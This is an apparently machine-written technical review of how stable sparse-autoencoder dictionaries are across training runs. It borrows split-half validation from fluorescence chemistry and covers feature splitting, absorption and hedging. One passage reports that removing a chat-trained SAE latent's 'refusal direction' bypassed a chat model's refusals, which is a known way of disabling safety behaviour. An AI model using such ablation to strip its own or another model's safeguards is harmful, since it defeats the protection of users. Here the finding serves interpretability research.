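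To show that the mechanism is possible, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional synthetic data from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

That rate is too low for latents that only rotate within the plane. Two random directions in a plane are within 46 degrees of each other a quarter of the time, so a latent with 20 candidates in the same plane would almost always find a match. Most of these latents probably pointed partly out of the plane. The experiment still makes it plausible that features in a shared subspace produce unstable latents.

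### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict each latent's stability from a single run. They used six statistics, including how often and how strongly the latent fires and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average congruence between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

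A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, and guessing would score 0.5. At k = 64, all six statistics together scored 0.87, crowding alone 0.82 and firing frequency alone 0.61. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.82 on Pythia-410M, almost as high as predictors fitted on those models.

The predictor scored 0.41 on GPT-2, worse than guessing. Lim and colleagues raised the score to 0.77 by rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. The statistic for reconstruction error varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, and GPT-2's very large first-token activations probably contributed to this. An analyst who reuses the predictor on a new network should rescale the statistics first, which doesn't require training more SAEs.

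Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. They considered two explanations. Crowded regions might contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents, while isolated latents arise by chance from the starting point. Or, if runs share a subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, a latent in a crowded part of it could pass the 0.7 cut-off by matching a nearby direction that represents something else.

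To decide between the explanations, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match and a correlation of at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the most isolated.

This is strong evidence that the same individual crowded latents recur across runs, and that their matches aren't due to a loose cut-off. It has less bearing on Gerasimov and colleagues' proposal about unstable latents, because the comparison covered only stable ones. Both accounts can be right if stable latents form tight clusters and unstable ones lie far apart in a subspace common to all runs. Comparing the activations of whole groups of unstable latents across runs would test this.

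### When a shared start produces agreement

Agreement between runs means little if the runs were similar from the beginning. The clearest case is a dispute over archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed as a cure for instability. An archetypal SAE requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of points in the data:

D = WC

The rows of D are the decoder directions, the rows of C are reference points, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Fel and colleagues used the centres of 32,000 k-means clusters as reference points. A relaxed version adds a small free adjustment to each direction. On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average congruence of 0.927 across runs, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance.

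Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this stability to the starting point. The published code begins with W as the identity matrix and no adjustment, so every dictionary starts as the same list of cluster centres. Only the encoders start differently. A similar problem arises in chemistry, where some programs start PARAFAC from a fixed calculation on the data instead of from random values. Repeating such a fit gives the same answer every time, so it can't show whether other solutions exist.

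Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilization" only for runs that start apart and move together. They followed pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M through 50 million tokens and measured the average distance (1 minus the congruence) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts converged to a distance of about 0.17. Archetypal dictionaries with the usual start stayed at zero throughout. With random starts, their distance fell from 0.88 to only 0.35, so the constraint slowed convergence.

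A second set of experiments separated the effect of the constraint from that of the random start. The distances in this table come from one-to-one pairing, and lower values mean closer agreement. The table also gives the share of variance explained.

| Model | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
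| Archetypal, usual start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Archetypal, constraint off | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |
| TopK, started at cluster centres | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

The last two rows are identical because turning off the constraint leaves an ordinary TopK SAE that starts at the cluster centres. These SAEs agreed more closely than archetypal ones, so the shared start is enough to explain the agreement, and the constraint reduces it. The experiments covered only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, with no search over training settings. But they test the claim directly, and Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The critique doesn't address their other results, such as the higher accuracy of archetypal SAEs at separating objects in synthetic collages. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive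 reconstructions.

An unsubtracted mean can also inflate agreement. If all cluster centres share a large offset from the origin, they point in similar directions even if their differences are unrelated. Suppose each centre is the sum of a common vector of length 0.75 and its own vector of length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles. The congruence between any two centres is then

0.75² / (0.75² + 1²) = 0.36

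Brzozowski and Chung found that the average congruence between cluster centres in Pythia-160M was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would have removed the mean offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. It is therefore unclear whether the offset affected the published scores.

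An analyst may compare models without knowing that they share a random start. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so similarities between dictionaries for different layers may partly reflect the shared seed. Most studies of seed stability also present the training text in the same order in every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match. A more independent test would change both the starting weights and the order of the text. An analyst can detect a shared start by computing the congruences between dictionaries before training. If the starts are independent, the average nearest-neighbour congruence should be about 0.14 for two dictionaries of 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions.

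### Making dictionaries more stable

Researchers have proposed several remedies besides aligned training. Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAEs use signed codes and penalize overlap between decoder directions that tend to be active together. For each such direction, the penalty sums its squared congruences with the others. A second version also replaces the one-step encoder with five rounds of refinement.

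Nelson and colleagues judged these SAEs by their codes as well as their dictionaries. They paired the latents of two runs and divided the number active in both runs on an input by the number active in either. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M with 40 active latents:

| SAE | Average congruence | Agreement of codes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
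| Signed codes, overlap penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Signed codes, overlap penalty, refined encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

An agreement of 0.40 means that two TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token, even though their dictionaries look similar. Signed codes alone raise this to about 31. The overlap penalty helped on DINOv2 but reduced agreement here, and the refined encoder gave the lowest error and the least agreement. On synthetic data, the full combination recovered almost identical dictionaries and codes in every run. Evidently, either real activations violate some of the method's assumptions or training fails to find the best solution, which is the explanation Nelson and colleagues favour.

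Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler fix, a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, mostly because the penalty eliminated latents that did not recur. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained live. About 600 of these recurred, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of reproducible latents roughly doubled.

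Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they did not test this. Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10 per cent of the decoder directions had a match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent stable at the same layer of the same network, using half as many latents. The penalty may help less when the original SAE is better trained.

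A third approach combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of separate SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on finding known concepts and on automatic interpretation, and slightly lower on two tests that involve removing latents. During the final training, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help reconstruction. The main disadvantage is having to train several SAEs to obtain one.

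### Comparing latents or subspaces

Whether single latents need to recur depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A label such as "citations of Supreme Court cases" applies to one latent's direction, so it carries over to another run only if that latent recurs. Removing a whole subspace from the activations has the same effect whichever directions describe it, so only the subspace needs to recur.

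Let Q and Q′ be matrices whose columns are r perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each subspace. Their overlap is

‖QᵀQ′‖² / r

where ‖QᵀQ′‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and averages r/d by chance. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) and its rotated version (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have an overlap of 1, although no latent in one pair is closer than 45 degrees to a latent in the other.

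Subspace comparisons are most informative for small groups of latents, because large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random planes have an average overlap of 0.003, while two random 480-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.63. The analyst should choose the groups within one run, for example by grouping latents that fire on the same tokens, because choosing them to maximise overlap with another run would make chance agreement more likely. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent than single features, but the GPT-2 study compared its unstable latents as one large set, so it is unclear whether small groups recur across runs.

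## Refitting on separate parts of the data

Fitting the model from random starts tests whether a given data set determines the factors, but every run uses the same data. If an instrument fault in a few samples produces a factor, that factor may appear in all ten runs. Chemists therefore also fit the model to separate parts of the data and check that the same factors appear in each, which they call split-half analysis. Nobody appears to have published a full equivalent for SAEs, although several experiments have changed the training text.

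### Four quarters and three tests

A single division into halves may be lucky or unlucky, so Harshman proposed dividing the data in several ways. In the version that Murphy and colleagues use, the analyst deals the samples in turn into four quarters, A to D, and joins the quarters into six halves:

| Test | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C and D |
| 2 | A and C | B and D |
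| 3 | A and D | B and C |

This design is called S4C6T3, for four splits, six combinations and three tests. An older design, S4C4T2, leaves out the third test. The two halves compared in a test never share a sample. Comparing AB with AC, for example, would be misleading because both contain quarter A.

The analyst then fits PARAFAC with the same number of factors to each half and pairs the factors across halves. A test succeeds if every factor has a match with a congruence above 0.95. The comparison covers only the excitation and emission loadings, because the halves contain different samples and therefore share no scores. When some tests succeed and others fail, Murphy and colleagues suggest refitting the difficult halves from more random starts or with a stricter stopping rule. A fit stuck in a local minimum can look like a real disagreement between halves.

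Repeated measurements of the same water should stay in the same quarter. Otherwise, a contaminated sample measured twice could appear in both halves, and the factor for its contaminant would pass the check.

### Splitting the bay samples by cruise

The San Francisco Bay samples came from four cruises, in February, April, July and October 2006. Murphy and colleagues validated a six-factor model of these samples in two ways. They first assigned groups of replicates to the quarters in turn, so that every half contained a similar mixture of samples. They then made each cruise a quarter, so that every half contained two seasons.

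The alternating halves gave more similar spectra, but Murphy and colleagues consider the split by cruise potentially more informative. Similar factors from different seasons are reasonably strong evidence that the main fluorescent components did not change with the time of year. Alternating halves can't provide that evidence, because each half contains samples from every season.

In one run in Murphy and colleagues' appendix, one of the six factors from the autumn and spring cruises had no match in the summer and winter cruises. The cruises had 33, 35, 68 and 69 samples, so the smallest half had only 68, from 12 sites, while the others had more than 100. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this size difference may explain why one half matched the others less well. Randomly cutting every half to 68 samples would test that explanation.

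The design also can't detect when a component disappears for one season, because a factor present in the other three would appear in every half and could pass every test. A factor present in only two seasons would fail the test that puts those seasons in the same half, and a factor present in only one would fail all three tests.

### When similar halves share a mistake

Murphy and colleagues warn that agreement between two similar halves shows only that the halves are similar, because the same wrong solution may fit both. Principal component analysis can produce such a solution. Suppose each sample contains one of two fluorophores, with emission spectra (4, 1) and (1, 4), measured at a single excitation wavelength. If both fluorophores are equally common and equally concentrated in each half, the first component, computed without centring, is (0.71, 0.71) in both halves. This component mixes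 the two spectra, but it passes the check with a congruence of 1.

Now suppose the first fluorophore is three times as concentrated in one half. The first component in that half becomes (0.96, 0.29). Its congruence with (0.71, 0.71) is 0.88, so the component fails the check, although the true spectra are the same in both halves. Splitting the data deliberately can therefore reveal a false factor that would pass with a random split.

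TLViz's *Replicability analysis* describes an extension for smaller data sets. The analyst divides the samples into five parts, leaves out one part at a time, and fits the model to the remaining 80 per cent. Comparing the five fits in pairs gives ten comparisons, and repeating the division ten times gives 100. The factor match score is the product of a factor's congruences in the compared modes, averaged over the factors. The guide marks 0.9 as a reference line for this score, which would be about the result if every factor had a congruence of 0.95 in both spectral modes.

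TLViz also recommends preprocessing each subset separately, so that no information leaks in from the omitted samples. Each fit uses more data than in a split-half test, but any two of the five subsets share three quarters of their samples. Fits to two of these subsets are therefore more likely to agree than fits to two non-overlapping halves, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### What seed studies leave untested

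The main studies of SAE stability resemble chemists' random starts more than split-half tests, because they keep the training text the same. Brzozowski and Chung point out that Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, also kept the text in the same order, while Fel and colleagues varied the order but not the starting dictionary. None of these designs can show whether a latent would reappear if the SAE were trained on different documents.

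Changing only the order of the training data can leave two SAEs with mostly different latents, even when they start from the same weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs with 16,384 latents after about 200 million activations, counting two latents as a match only if their cosine similarity is above 0.9. Between different seeds, 20 per cent of latents matched, compared with 30 per cent between two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order. The second figure comes from a single pair of runs.

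Match rates also depend heavily on how much data the SAEs are trained on. In the same study, when SAEs were trained on only 12,288 distinct activations, repeated throughout training, 0.0037 per cent of latents matched between seeds, which is less than one latent in the whole dictionary. A low match rate between two halves could therefore reflect a small sample, a different data order or different starting weights, as well as different text.

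### What happens when the training text changes

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) is an early case study of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

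They then looked for the network's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did. Removing the chat-trained latent's direction from the network also bypassed refusals more effectively than removing that of the closest Pile-trained latent, which seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general.

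The difference came more from the text than from the network. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of network and text, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary with the seed. But chat data helped with both networks, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. Harmful instructions are probably so rare in the Pile that a latent for them would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss.

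*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports both similar and dissimilar latents in SAEs trained on different web collections. One of its comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training text, because one SAE was trained on 100 million tokens with 32 active latents and the other on 8.2 billion with 16.

Training text can also change how many latents SAEs trained from different seeds share. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the network generated from only a start-of-text marker. They expected text unfamiliar to the network to make dictionaries less stable. On Pythia-2.8B, SAEs from two seeds shared 29 per cent of latents when trained on the network's own text, 22 per cent on each of two instruction datasets, and 13 per cent on a third, FLAN.

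Self-generated text had no advantage over ordinary web text. On four of five other models, it gave slightly lower agreement between seeds than either of two web collections. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was too narrow. Because agreement between seeds varies with the kind of text, a split-half test needs a separate seed baseline for each kind. These figures compare seeds within each collection, so they don't show whether a latent learned from one collection reappears in another.

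*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) comes closer to a deliberate split. It covers SAEs trained on embeddings, the vectors a language model produces to represent texts. The embeddings come from 13 datasets containing 90 million texts, and one comparison is between the datasets built from Wikipedia and the others. Across all pairs of different training sets, SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents at a cut-off of 0.7. Principal component analyses shared at most 15 per cent of their directions, with a median of 1 per cent.

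As the two-fluorophore example would predict, principal components change when the proportions of the underlying signals change, while many SAE latents still reappear. This is good evidence that SAEs recover something more general than the main directions of variance in one collection. It doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the text, because changing only the seed often leaves a similar share of latents unmatched.

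Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of text rather than its kind. They trained SAEs on random subsets of activations from Gemma 2 2B and used Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents to compare them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: shared latents | L1 penalty: shared latents |
|---|---|---|
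| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest codes across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, so good reconstruction doesn't show that half of the data is enough for a split-half test.

These rates may even be too high, because the runs may have begun from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list for the L1 dictionaries, the matching latents have the same index number, such as 2782 in both, which would be very unlikely by chance in dictionaries with thousands of latents. The subsets also came from the same stream of text as the reference, so the experiment measures the effect of sample size and doesn't replace a comparison of separate halves.

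### A split-half design for dictionaries

A neural version could follow the chemists' procedure with a few changes:

1. Remove exact and near duplicates from the whole collection. Keep related documents together, such as chapters of a book or translations of the same text, as a chemist does with replicates.
2. Deal whole documents at random into four quarters with equal numbers of tokens, and join the quarters into six halves.
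3. Make a second set of quarters that differ deliberately, for example news, fiction, computer code and scientific papers. Languages or publication dates would also work.
4. Train at least two SAEs on each half, with different starting weights and a different order of text. Give every SAE the same number of tokens, latents and active latents.
5. Pair the latents as in a seed study, both within each half and between halves.
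6. Run all the SAEs on reserved documents that none of them saw in training, and compare when the paired latents are active.

Dividing by document matters because the tokens in a document share a subject, a style and often whole phrases. Suppose only one document in the collection discusses a certain court case, in 1,000 tokens. Splitting by token puts about 500 of them in each half, so both SAEs may learn a latent for that document. Splitting by document puts them all in one half, so the latent can't pass unless it also responds to something in the other half.

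When chemists fit PARAFAC to two halves of a dataset, the halves have no samples in common, so they cannot compare the scores sample by sample. A trained SAE can encode any new token, so the analyst can run both SAEs on the reserved documents and compare their activations as well as their decoder directions.

When preprocessing the activations, the analyst can subtract each half's mean and divide each half by a single number, which leaves the decoder directions comparable. Scaling each neuron separately within each half would stretch the two activation spaces differently, so the analyst would have to undo the scaling before computing congruences.

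The two SAEs trained on the same half provide the seed-only baseline. They should read the text in different orders, because SAEs trained on different halves necessarily do. The runs being compared should never share starting weights.

### Reading the match rates

The percentages in this table are invented. They show the share of latents that recur in four imaginary dictionaries, assuming the seed baseline is the same in every half.

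| Dictionary | Same half, different seeds | Random halves | Deliberate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| Q | 60% | 58% | 30% |
| R | 60% | 40% | 38% |
| S | 20% | 20% | 19% |

In dictionary P, changing the text has little effect, so nearly all the instability comes from training. Latents that recur between seeds also recur on different kinds of text, which is the best of the four results.

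Dictionary Q would look just as good if the analyst ran only the random split. The deliberate split shows that about half of the latents that normally recur depend on the kind of text. Some may represent real features that occur only in code, for example. Others may be mixtures whose directions change with the proportions of each kind of text, like the principal component in the fluorescence example. The reserved documents help separate the two cases. If a latent is active only on code and has no match in the SAE trained on news and fiction, the more likely explanation is that this SAE lacked the training examples to learn it. If the unmatched latent is active on ordinary prose that both halves contain, it is more likely to be a shifting mixture.

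For dictionary R, refits on random halves of the data differ much more than refits with different seeds. Many latents depend on the particular documents, so the halves are probably too small for a dictionary of that size. Splitting the data by kind of text adds almost no further difference, which is evidence against it having a strong effect. The analyst should train on more text before interpreting those latents.

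Dictionary S shows almost no effect from changing the text, but only a fifth of its latents recur even when the text stays the same, so the test provides little information about the rest.

When agreement between seeds differs between the two halves of the data, the lower figure is a sensible ceiling for agreement across the halves. Cho and colleagues found 29 per cent agreement between seeds on Pythia-2.8B's own text and 13 per cent on FLAN. If an SAE trained on Pythia's text shared 12 per cent of its latents with an SAE trained on FLAN, that would be nearly as much as two FLAN-trained SAEs share.

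With only two seeds per half, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance. All the latents in a run share its starting weights and text, so the 16,384 latents are not independent tests. The analyst should judge the uncertainty from the spread between runs, and add seeds if that spread is as large as the effect of the split.

### Rare features

Rare features are the hardest to test by splitting. Suppose an SAE needs 20 documents about a subject to learn a latent for it, and the collection contains 30. An SAE trained on everything can learn the latent. After a random split, the two halves can't both have 20 such documents, and about 90 per cent of the time neither does. The latent would fail even though it represents a real subject. (The threshold of 20 is invented, and real SAEs have no such sharp limit.)

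A deliberate split makes this problem worse because it can put every example of a feature in one half of the data. The refusal latent that Kissane and colleagues found would probably fail a comparison between models fitted separately to chat and general text, although removing its direction changed the network's behaviour as expected.

The analyst should therefore distinguish latents that fail to reappear from latents the split can't test. To do this, the analyst can train an SAE on the whole collection, run it on both halves, and count the documents in each half on which each latent is active. A latent active on thousands of documents in each half should reappear if it is sound. The split can't fairly test a latent that is active on three documents in one half and none in the other. Reporting match rates separately for common and rare latents also keeps many rare ones from dominating the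 average.

For subjects known in advance, the analyst can divide the relevant documents evenly between the quarters. TLViz similarly suggests preserving the mix of sample types in each subset. Another option is to leave out a fifth of the documents instead of half, which keeps more examples in every run. In the invented case, each subset would keep 24 of the 30 documents on average, enough to learn the latent, but the subsets would overlap.

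### What the check costs

Repeatedly refitting a model to a small array takes little compute. The TLViz example script fits PARAFAC to simulated data 1,000 times in under two minutes. The full design for SAEs needs 12 training runs for the random split, two for each of the six halves, and another 12 for the deliberate split. If each run uses half of the usual training text, the 24 runs are equivalent to 12 ordinary ones.

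A reduced version would use one random split and one deliberate split. With two seeds per half, that takes eight half-length runs, equivalent to four full-length ones. This version keeps the seed baseline and both kinds of split, but it doesn't protect against an unlucky random split. SAEs trained on the same half can share stored activations, so the analyst has to run the language model over each document only once.

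Saving computation by training on fewer tokens is riskier, because the match rate can collapse while reconstruction still looks good. Text is usually easier to collect than water samples, so the analyst can often make each half as large as a normal training set, though this takes more computation. Another option is to use a narrower dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, SAEs with 2,048 latents reached a match rate of 31 per cent between seeds after about 100 million activations, compared with 20 per cent for the wider SAEs after twice as many. A successful split-half test of the narrow dictionary would not validate the wider one, which has many more rare latents to check.

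## Choosing the number of factors when the checks disagree

Chemists use all the checks to decide how many factors to fit. The checks often give different numbers, even when the candidates run only from two to seven. Someone training an SAE has to choose two such numbers, the dictionary size and the number of latents active on each token. A wrong choice of either can produce latents that look sound and reappear in every refit.

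### Too few factors or too many

A PARAFAC model with too few factors merges the signals of distinct substances, while one with too many splits one signal between two factors or uses a spare factor to fit noise.

Each check detects one of these errors better than the other. Adding a factor never worsens the best possible fit, so a high percentage of explained variance can't show when to stop. Residual plots mainly reveal missing factors, because an unmodelled signal leaves a peak in the residuals and an extra factor doesn't. Core consistency and the split-half test mainly reveal extra factors. In the split-half test, a factor fitted to noise in one half is unlikely to appear in the other, but a model with too few factors can pass if both halves merge the same substances.

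On easy data, some checks rule out too few factors and others rule out too many, leaving one number. For example, if the residuals have leftover peaks with three factors but not with four, and core consistency falls from 95 with four factors to 10 with five, only the four-factor model passes both checks.

Models of natural water with five or more factors often pass the residual and split-half checks but fail core consistency, so there may be no number of factors that passes all three. Murphy and colleagues conclude that for such samples core consistency may protect too much against over-fitting and too little against under-fitting. They advise combining several methods, since none is sufficient alone, and accept that some subjectivity is unavoidable. Some published models under-fit by merging protein-like and humic-like signals into one factor, and others show clear signs of over-fitting.

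The split-half result deserves more weight when it disagrees with core consistency, because noise rarely produces the same spectrum in both halves, whereas a small departure from trilinearity can sharply lower core consistency. But a split-half failure is weaker evidence when the halves are small.

Papalexakis automated the choice in a program called AutoTen. It fits models with two factors up to a set limit, sorts their core consistencies into a high and a low group, and picks the largest model in the high group. If the scores for two to six factors are 95, 90, 60, 5 and 0, it picks four. On simulated arrays with two to five true factors, AutoTen came closer to the true number than three alternatives did. However, the search limit was always twice the true number, so the program was given information about the answer. On a week of taxi positions in Beijing, it found no good structure on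 a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, but found eight factors on a grid of 100 by 100. The number of factors therefore depended on the data's resolution as well as the traffic. AutoTen also relies on core consistency alone, so it would probably choose too few factors on natural water.

### Splitting as the dictionary grows

Reconstruction error gives little guidance on how large a dictionary should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 latents to 98,304, with between 35 and 44 latents active per token. As the dictionary grew, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced it by 18 per cent and the last by 6 per cent, with no sharp bend to suggest where to stop.

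As a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace one general latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose words beginning with a capital L add (1, 0.3) to the activation and words beginning with a lowercase l add (1, −0.3). One latent along (1, 0) represents both kinds of word, with a squared error of 0.09 for each word. With a second latent, the SAE can give each case its own direction and remove the error while still using one active latent per word.

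Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair of latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent raised the score for L sharply but hardly changed the score for N. A chemist would call two factors for one substance an error, but Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a fault in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and some uses need the finer distinction.

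A larger dictionary may also contain latents for things that the smaller one missed. To separate the two cases, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent is novel and adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent repeats something already there and has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them. On GPT-2, latents whose congruence with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error. The cut-off was 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so it doesn't carry over between networks.

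By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest, and adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have a congruence of about 0.3 with it. Between SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7, so retraining alone can't explain most of the novel latents. This is good evidence that the smallest SAE had too few factors.

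Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square needs only one. The second code is sparser, but it doesn't show that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

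Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE described the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

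The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts are far from a full description of them. A network could also have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to point partly towards science and German. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that many latents in a large dictionary share structure, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the network's real units.

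### Absorption

Splitting does more harm in feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent stops firing whenever the specific one is active. This can happen when one feature always implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for "short", so that the word "short" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE can represent this activation faithfully with one latent for each direction, both at a strength of 1. It can also tilt the second latent to (0.71, 0.71) and reconstruct the activation with that latent alone, at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as exact, but the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. With encoder weights of (1, −1), the first latent still activates on other words that start with S, but not on "short".

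Chanin and colleagues found this case in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents. One latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's congruence with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing it damaged the network's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took out its component along that direction, removing the latent had no significant effect, so that component had carried the information.

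In a simulation, an SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger dictionaries and fewer active latents made it more common. They counted absorption only when the general latents were completely silent and one other latent clearly dominated, so their count probably understates the problem.

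### Hedging

Hedging is worst in small dictionaries, whereas absorption tends to affect large ones. In hedging, a dictionary with no latent for a feature reduces its error by mixing part of that feature into latents for correlated features.

Suppose that 30 tokens have the activation (1, 0), where only a general feature is active, and ten have (1, 1), where a specific feature is active too. The dictionary has one latent and no offset. If the latent points along (1, 0), it cannot reconstruct the specific feature on those ten tokens, and the total squared error is 10. The best direction, about (0.96, 0.29), reduces the error to 7.0. That direction is the first principal component of the uncentred data, and it mixes the two features as a principal component mixes the spectra of two fluorophores.

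Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on two simulated features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one without mixing in the other. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent also included the second at about a quarter of the first's strength. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second. A stronger L1 penalty prevented the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and could also occur separately.

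To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training both the enlarged and the original version, and compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents cover. The score subtracts the change along random directions. It was highest for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. It isn't a pure measure of hedging, because ordinary splitting would also raise it when a general latent moves away from cases that a new latent takes over. In one trial with a single added latent, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

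Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs compromise by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one and requiring each to reconstruct the activation by itself. This reduces absorption because a general latent in a small inner dictionary has to fire on all its cases, but the inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues gave each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This improved results on classification with few latents, feature splitting and one test of concept removal, but heavier inner weights did better on a second removal test.

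### The wrong number of active latents

The second choice, the number of active latents, can cause mixing even when the dictionary is the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. The SAE recovered every feature with 11 active latents and still learned many of them correctly with 18, but with 5, every latent mixed several features.

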